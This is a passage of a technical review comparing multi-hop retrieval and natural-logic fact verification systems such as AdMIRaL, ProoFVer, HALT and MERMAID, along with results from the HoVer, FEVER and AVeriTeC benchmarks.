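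Krishna and colleagues had run a larger study on ProoFVer, with 15 people and 360 judgements. Participants predicted its verdict correctly 81.67% of the time with proofs and 69.44% with evidence alone. These results better support the claim that natural-logic proofs help people anticipate a system's decisions. However, the advantage almost disappeared (66.67% against 65%) when the verdict was "not enough information", the one closest to AdMIRaL's judgement that the evidence is insufficient. The advantage shrank partly because participants filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge.

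Both studies tested whether people could predict a decision, not whether they could tell if it was right. AdMIRaL's proofs are faithful because the labels alone determine the decision, but BART can still choose the wrong labels. Three in ten of AdMIRaL's "insufficient" judgements on multi-hop claims were wrong, and each came with a faithful proof. ProoFVer has the same weakness. It missed the word "mistakenly" in a claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, and classified the claim as "supported". A careful user could spot that mistake in the proof, which is an advantage over a verdict alone.

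### Numbers, dates and the later proof systems

Aly and Vlachos acknowledge that natural logic is not suited to reasoning about numbers or time ranges. Krishna and colleagues give the example of a claim that North Vietnam existed only from 1934 to 1940, when the evidence gives 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compared the start years and the end years separately and labelled each pair as alternation, a contradiction. Under its rules, two contradictions lead to a verdict of not enough information, so it failed to refute the claim.

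Vlachos's group later worked on the training data and the arithmetic. QA-NatVer prompts a language model with yes-or-no questions about each pair of phrases, such as whether one is a paraphrase of the other, and chooses independence if every answer is no. This greatly reduces the need for training proofs. With 32 annotated claims, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% accuracy on FEVER, or 70.3% with a stronger language model. ProoFVer reached 36.2% when trained on the same claims and 78.5% when trained on more than 140,000. Annotators judged 87.8% of QA-NatVer's labels correct. Aly and colleagues do not cover numbers and dates, and they warn users not to confuse explainability with correctness.

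*TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) addresses claims that require arithmetic. In one example, the claim is that Ortegal, a district in Spain, had three municipalities in 2018, and the evidence is a table that lists the municipalities one by one. The table doesn't state the total, so phrase matching alone might label the relation independence and continue the search even though the evidence was already complete. TabVer has a language model generate the question of how many municipalities there were and answer it by counting the rows. The count is four, which conflicts with the claim, so the label is alternation.

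On FEVEROUS claims that need only tables, TabVer's accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 68.0% for the best classifier trained on the same 64 examples. Its arithmetic was uneven, and in a manual check it handled only 46.4% of the counting cases correctly. It also can't chain several relations for one phrase, as the step from Tunisia to Africa requires. Aly and Vlachos list this as a limitation for multi-hop claims.

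A third system needs no training proofs. In *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024) have Llama3-8B split the claim, match its parts with evidence and answer questions about each pair. The system averaged 59.9% accuracy across four English datasets, about nine points higher than QA-NatVer when QA-NatVer used the same language model and was not trained on proofs. Llama3-8B averaged 62.7% when asked directly for a verdict, although the proofs did better on two of the four datasets. Strong and colleagues do not try to extend natural logic.

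Aly's Cambridge thesis, *Neuro-symbolic fact verification* (2024), combines the stopping rule with the methods for small training sets and tables in one system. The three later papers evaluate verdicts, mostly using evidence already chosen for the system. They do not test whether better labels would raise AdMIRaL's two-hop recall from 0.71 to the perfect judge's 0.74.

### HALT and other stopping rules

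Language-model agents that search in several rounds also have to decide when to stop. Some methods use a single signal about the whole search, such as the model's internal uncertainty (SeaKR) or a learned estimate of whether searching further is worthwhile (Stop-RAG). In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) propose a rule closer to AdMIRaL's, which checks the evidence part by part.

HALT starts with a list of the facts that a question requires, one for each hop. A language model can write this list before the search begins. After each round, a small trained model compares the new sentences with each fact and labels every pair as a match, a partial match or no match. The agent stops when every fact has a match.

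Roh and Han tested HALT on three sets of multi-hop questions, with an agent that rarely stopped on its own. With facts written by a language model, HALT cut the number of search rounds by 17%, 18% and 2%, and answer accuracy stayed within the two-point margin they had set. With facts taken from the datasets' annotations, it cut them by 37%, 45% and 20%, but on one dataset, HotpotQA, Roh and Han could not rule out an accuracy loss of more than two points. On a timed sample of HotpotQA questions, HALT with model-written facts cut the average time from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds. Checking the evidence took only 5–7% of the total time, so stopping early can save time if the check is fast enough.

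These savings came from small collections that always contained the required evidence. When the agent searched all of Wikipedia, HALT stopped it on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, down from 67.6%, even with the annotated facts. The number of rounds fell by just 4%.

HALT also helped with a larger agent that often stopped before every fact had a match. In those cases, Roh and Han made the agent keep searching until HALT found all the matches or the search reached its limit. With model-written facts, this raised accuracy across all questions by 7.1, 2.8 and 3.6 points on the three datasets.

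HALT has no label for a contradiction, so it would need changes before it could check claims. If its list for the Emmy claim included "the host was Iraqi", Meyers's page would not match that item, and the agent would keep searching even though it had already found the evidence refuting the claim.

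## How the retriever compares with earlier and later search methods

Aly and Vlachos tested AdMIRaL on FEVER, on the FEVEROUS claims that need only sentences as evidence (FEVEROUS-S, about 41% of the total) and on HoVer, a dataset whose claims need two to four Wikipedia articles. AdMIRaL matched or beat every other retriever in their comparison on claims that need two documents, but Baleen did better on HoVer as a whole. AdMIRaL needed far less storage than the dense retrievers but took longer than Baleen to answer a query.

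### How HoVer adds documents to a claim

For *HOVER*, Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers turn question-answer pairs from HotpotQA into claims that need two articles to check. One claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, introduced for the 2006 model year, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. To add a third article, a worker replaced his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". To add a fourth, a worker also replaced the car's name with "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives".

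In HoVer, every required article counts as a hop, so a four-hop claim doesn't always need four rounds of search. Here, one round could find the pages on the CART season and Trevor Bayne, and a second could find those on Carpentier and the Ford Fusion.

Searching for articles that share words with a claim works much less well when the claim requires evidence from more articles. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the top 100 pages from a TF-IDF search included every required article for 80% of two-hop claims, 39% of three-hop claims and 15% of four-hop claims. Their dataset has about 26,000 claims and only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", because annotators could not reliably tell refuted claims from those with too little information.

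### Recall in 2022

The hyperlink system in this table is Stammbach's, which follows links from pages it has already found.

| Retriever | FEVER, two-hop Recall@5 | FEVEROUS-S, two-hop Recall@5 | HoVer, overall Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdMIRaL, first hop only | 0.357 | 0.441 | 0.470 |
| Hyperlinks | 0.667 | 0.506 | 0.641 |
| MDR | 0.691 | – | – |
| Baleen | – | – | 0.922 |
| AdMIRaL | 0.705 | 0.610 | 0.817 |

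AdMIRaL's lead over MDR on FEVER is only 1.4 points. Aly and Vlachos took MDR's figure from the MDR paper, so a small difference in how the two papers count recall could account for the gap. The lead over the hyperlink system is more reliable because they ran that comparison themselves. It is about 4 points on FEVER, 10 on FEVEROUS-S and 18 on HoVer.

Baleen's figures also come from its own paper. On HoVer's two-hop claims, Baleen and AdMIRaL both had a recall of 0.977, so Baleen's overall lead comes entirely from three- and four-hop claims. The test used the 2,000 supported claims in the development set, of which 521 are two-hop. If the overall figures average over all 2,000, recall on the longer claims was about 0.76 for AdMIRaL and 0.90 for Baleen.

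One possible reason is a shortage of training data for the later hops. AdMIRaL trains a separate title generator for each hop, and HoVer has 9,052 two-hop training claims but only 3,035 four-hop ones. Baleen's dense index doesn't fully explain its lead, because ColBERT-Hop, a simpler system that also uses one, reached only 0.748.

The missing scores in the FEVEROUS-S column matter because it is the largest of the three collections. It uses whole Wikipedia pages, while FEVER and HoVer use only the introductions. Aly and Vlachos could not run the dense retrievers on it with their single GPU and 64GB of memory. AdMIRaL's 0.610 is therefore the best score among the systems they could run, and the experiment doesn't show what Baleen would have scored.

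### Storage and speed

| On HoVer | AdMIRaL | Hyperlinks | Baleen | MDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 3.3GB | about 3GB | 16.0GB | 32.1GB |
| Time to build the index | 2 min 32 s | 2 min 32 s | 290 min 12 s | – |
| Time per query | 2.87 s | 0.69 s | 1.94 s | – |
| Time per query, collection twice the size | 2.88 s | – | 2.30 s | – |

Baleen's storage figure is for ColBERTv2, a compressed dense index. The original ColBERT index would take 81.3GB. On FEVEROUS-S, ColBERTv2 would take 124.2GB and AdMIRaL 20.7GB.

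The BM25 index takes up 3.0GB of AdMIRaL's 3.3GB. The saving therefore comes from fetching the first pages by matching words, and the hyperlink system has the same advantage. The figures leave out the neural models. For a four-hop claim, AdMIRaL needs GENRE, a sentence ranker, a proof generator and a separate title generator for each later hop, so its total memory use is higher than the table suggests.

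Faster indexing is the clearest practical benefit. Collections of news or reference articles change constantly, and a system that takes five hours to index a small part of Wikipedia is harder to keep up to date than one that takes under three minutes.

AdMIRaL is predicted, but not shown, to be faster than MDR and Baleen on large collections. MDR and Baleen search the whole collection at every hop, so their search time should grow with its size, while AdMIRaL searches the whole collection only for its first retrieval. However, Baleen was faster in both of Aly and Vlachos's measurements.

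A rough estimate of where AdMIRaL would overtake it comes from drawing a straight line through each system's two measurements. If $s$ is the size of the collection relative to HoVer's, the times in seconds are:

$$
T_{\text{Baleen}}(s)=1.58+0.36s \qquad T_{\text{AdMIRaL}}(s)=2.86+0.01s
$$

The lines cross at $s\approx3.7$. FEVEROUS-S is about seven times the size of HoVer's collection, and at that size the formulas give 4.1 seconds for Baleen and 2.9 for AdMIRaL. This extrapolates from only two points per system and could easily be wrong. Many dense indexes use approximate search, which skips most of the stored vectors. If Baleen's does, its time would grow less than linearly. An index too large for memory would make the time grow faster.

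The hyperlink system is also four times faster than AdMIRaL. On FEVER as a whole, where most claims need evidence from one page, the hyperlink system's Recall@5 was 0.945 and AdMIRaL's was 0.956. A user checking a similar mix of claims against Wikipedia might reasonably prefer the hyperlink system because it is simpler and faster.

### How much depends on Wikipedia

With hyperlinks added to its input, AdMIRaL reached a two-hop recall of 0.85 on FEVER, compared with 0.667 for Stammbach's system, which also used hyperlinks. Links were evidently more useful when a trained model chose among them than when the system gave every linked page the same penalty. However, the links did not improve AdMIRaL's exact match, so they brought more of the right pages into the top five without putting the right pair first more often.

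Links are a good guide to the evidence in HoVer because of how its claims were written. To make a three-hop claim, a worker replaced the title of one article with a description taken from another article that linked to it. For example, the page on the 1997 CART season links to Carpentier's page. A system that finds the linking article can therefore reach the one whose title was replaced by following a single link.

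AdMIRaL probably benefits from this even without access to the links. A sentence that links to a page usually contains its name, and BART can copy that name as the next title. In a collection of news reports, a sentence might name a person whose name isn't the title of any document. Two reports might also share a headline, but AdMIRaL assumes every document has a unique title.

Aly and Vlachos say they know of no large fact verification dataset built without Wikipedia's links. Professional fact-checkers also use news articles and scientific papers, and AdMIRaL's results don't show how well it would search them.

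### Whether better retrieval improved verdicts

The AdMIRaL paper reports only document retrieval results. It gives no FEVER or FEVEROUS score, so it doesn't show whether finding more of the right pages led to more correct verdicts. The winning system in the FEVEROUS competition lost more evidence when selecting it from the retrieved pages than when retrieving the pages, so a gain in page recall can easily disappear before the evidence reaches a verdict model.

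In *MRR-FV*, Zheng, Li and colleagues did run an end-to-end test of a later system with a similar design. Their system uses BART to generate evidence sentences, with a prefix tree that allows only sentences from the candidate pool. Before each hop, another model compresses the claim and the earlier evidence into a short query. The system scored 78.25 on the FEVER test set, using a measure that requires a correct verdict and a complete evidence set. The score fell to 77.02 when they replaced the multi-hop search with a single round, and to 77.82 when they replaced the generator with a dense retriever.

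Both effects look small, but few FEVER claims need several pages. If the entire gain from multi-hop search came from the roughly 12% of claims with evidence on more than one page, the gain on those claims would be about ten points. The 0.4-point gain from generating evidence is weaker support for AdMIRaL's approach. It suggests that the main reason to avoid a dense index is the computing resources it requires.

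HoVer should be a better test, since all its claims need at least two articles. *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SR-MFV, which represents the claim and the evidence so far as a graph of connected words and uses this graph to search for the next sentence. Its verdict accuracy was 79.05% on two-hop claims, 77.93% on three-hop claims and 78.36% on four-hop claims. With a single round of retrieval, accuracy fell by only 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0 points respectively.

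Verdict accuracy on HoVer is only a rough measure of retrieval quality, though. Jiang and colleagues found that a model chose the right verdict for 63.7% of claims with no evidence, 73.7% with retrieved evidence, and 81.2% with all the required evidence. Even a perfect retriever could therefore have added only 7.5 points to their baseline. Their stricter score, which required both the right verdict and complete evidence, was 14.9%. SR-MFV's small losses may be because its verdict model can often choose correctly without the second document, rather than because a single round of search finds it.

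### Language models that write their own queries

In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) built a program for HoVer in which a general language model writes each search query in ordinary words. A ColBERTv2 index returns passages, and the model summarises the facts found so far before writing the next query. The program repeats this for four hops and returns up to 100 passages.

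Ziems and colleagues measured a Recall@100 of 60.6% using Qwen3-8B with no tuning. Optimising the prompts raised it to 69.3%, and adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful searches, raised it to 71.5%. A variant of the training method reached 75.3%. These results can't be compared directly with AdMIRaL's 0.817 because Ziems and colleagues tested on 500 claims from HoVer's training split, while Aly and Vlachos tested on supported claims from the development split.

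For one claim about a web series, the untuned model wrote a full question and found none of the three required documents. After reinforcement learning, it wrote a list of names ("Alex Wise Jessica Stroup Kyle Iron Fist Marvel Cinematic Universe") and found all three. Training also changed some of the summaries. For the claim that the Manning Field is named after the quarterback Eli Manning, the untuned model listed this as a fact before finding any evidence for it, while the trained model wrote that the search results didn't mention it. This note works much like an independence label in AdMIRaL's proofs, but it didn't require anyone to create training proofs.

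The program also doesn't need page titles or labels for which page to find next, since its training reward depends only on the final set of passages. It would be easier to use on a collection of news articles than AdMIRaL. But it again requires the dense index that Aly and Vlachos wanted to avoid, and its reinforcement learning took an average of 18.7 hours on two high-end GPUs across the tasks tested.

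*MERMAID* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a language model choose its own search tools. One model breaks the claim into subjects, relations and objects. Another then takes up to five steps, and at each step it can search Wikipedia, search Google or give a verdict. The system also stores evidence for use with later claims. On samples of 100 HoVer claims, reusing stored evidence reduced the number of searches from 348 to 216 and raised macro-averaged F1 from 0.61 to 0.63.

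MERMAID's best F1 scores were 0.72, 0.59 and 0.63 for two, three and four hops, each between one and four points above the strongest earlier system. With samples this small, random variation could produce gains of that size. Cao and colleagues don't report how often MERMAID found all the articles required for HoVer claims, so the scores don't show whether its failures came from searching or reasoning.

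*ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has no search step. It gives a language model the annotators' evidence and has it work out who or what each description in the claim refers to, then check the claim part by part. The model reviews its output after each reasoning step. This is meant to prevent errors such as replacing "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with *War Dogs*, which removes the wrong release year from the claim before the model has checked it.

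| System | Evidence | HoVer claims tested | Measure | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-MFV | Retrieved | Development set | Verdict accuracy | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| MERMAID | Retrieved | Samples of 100 | Verdict macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| ReflectFact | Supplied | 4,000 | Verdict macro-F1 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The gap between MERMAID and ReflectFact in the table doesn't show how much having to search lowers scores, because the two systems used different language models and different samples of claims. ReflectFact's F1 fell by almost ten points between two-hop and four-hop claims, even though it had all the evidence for both. Longer claims are harder to reason about as well as harder to search for, so a drop in verdict scores with more hops doesn't by itself show poor retrieval.

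### Evidence for real-world claims

Vlachos and his colleagues have since moved their shared tasks from claims written for a benchmark to claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which systems had to verify 1,000 such claims using open-weights models on a single GPU, in an average of one minute per claim. The winning team, CTU AIC, scored 33.17%.

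AVeriTeC gives credit for a correct verdict only if the evidence passes a threshold. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into separate facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports:

$$
\text{evidence recall}=\frac{\text{annotators' facts supported by the system's evidence}}{\text{all of the annotators' facts}}
$$

Extra evidence doesn't lower the score, but only the first ten questions and answers from each system count.

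Getting the verdict alone right is fairly easy because 71.9% of the test claims are refuted, so a system could reach that accuracy by answering "refuted" every time. If the winner's verdicts were at least that accurate, the evidence check rejected more than half of the correct verdicts. This is good reason to think evidence was still the larger problem, at least for systems with limited computing power.

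For each claim, the organisers supplied an average of 593 documents with usable text, so the systems did not have to search the whole web. The organisers also included the annotators' sources when they collected the pages. The main difficulty was therefore picking out the right passages from these documents. Some failures may also be due to the measure, since a system can find good evidence that supports few of the facts the annotators happened to record.

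Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the next task in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. It used 352 test claims that combine text and images. The winning team, HUMANE, scored 0.5455, equivalent to 192 claims, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.1136, equivalent to 40. Systems could search the web as well as a supplied collection, which again included the annotators' sources.

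A system needed an evidence recall of at least 0.3 to get credit for its verdict. For a claim with three pieces of reference evidence, which is about average, finding one was enough. This was much more lenient than FEVEROUS, where a system had to return a complete evidence set. AVerImaTeC's winner also faced different claims and looser limits on computing power than AVeriTeC's winner did, so the rise from 33% to 55% doesn't show that retrieval improved in a year.

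The winner, HUMANE, probably lost some credit because of its evidence, even with the lenient threshold. A system that always answered "refuted" would have given the right verdict for 78.1% of claims. If HUMANE's verdicts were at least that accurate, at least about 30% of its correct verdicts failed the evidence check.

A multi-hop retriever that picked the right address would still have failed if the page behind it was blank. The HUMANE team noticed that many pages in the supplied collection were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, because the organisers' software had failed to extract the text. The team collected the pages again with a tool that controls a real browser, which increased the text available for checking the written part of the claims by 24.4%.

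Some real claims also need evidence that neither the claim nor the first document points to. One AVeriTeC claim is that the US succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, which seems to support the claim. They then asked whether emissions rose after 2017, found that they did, and chose the verdict "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". AdMIRaL's sufficiency check would probably have stopped the search before that last question, because the first two answers already match every phrase of the claim.
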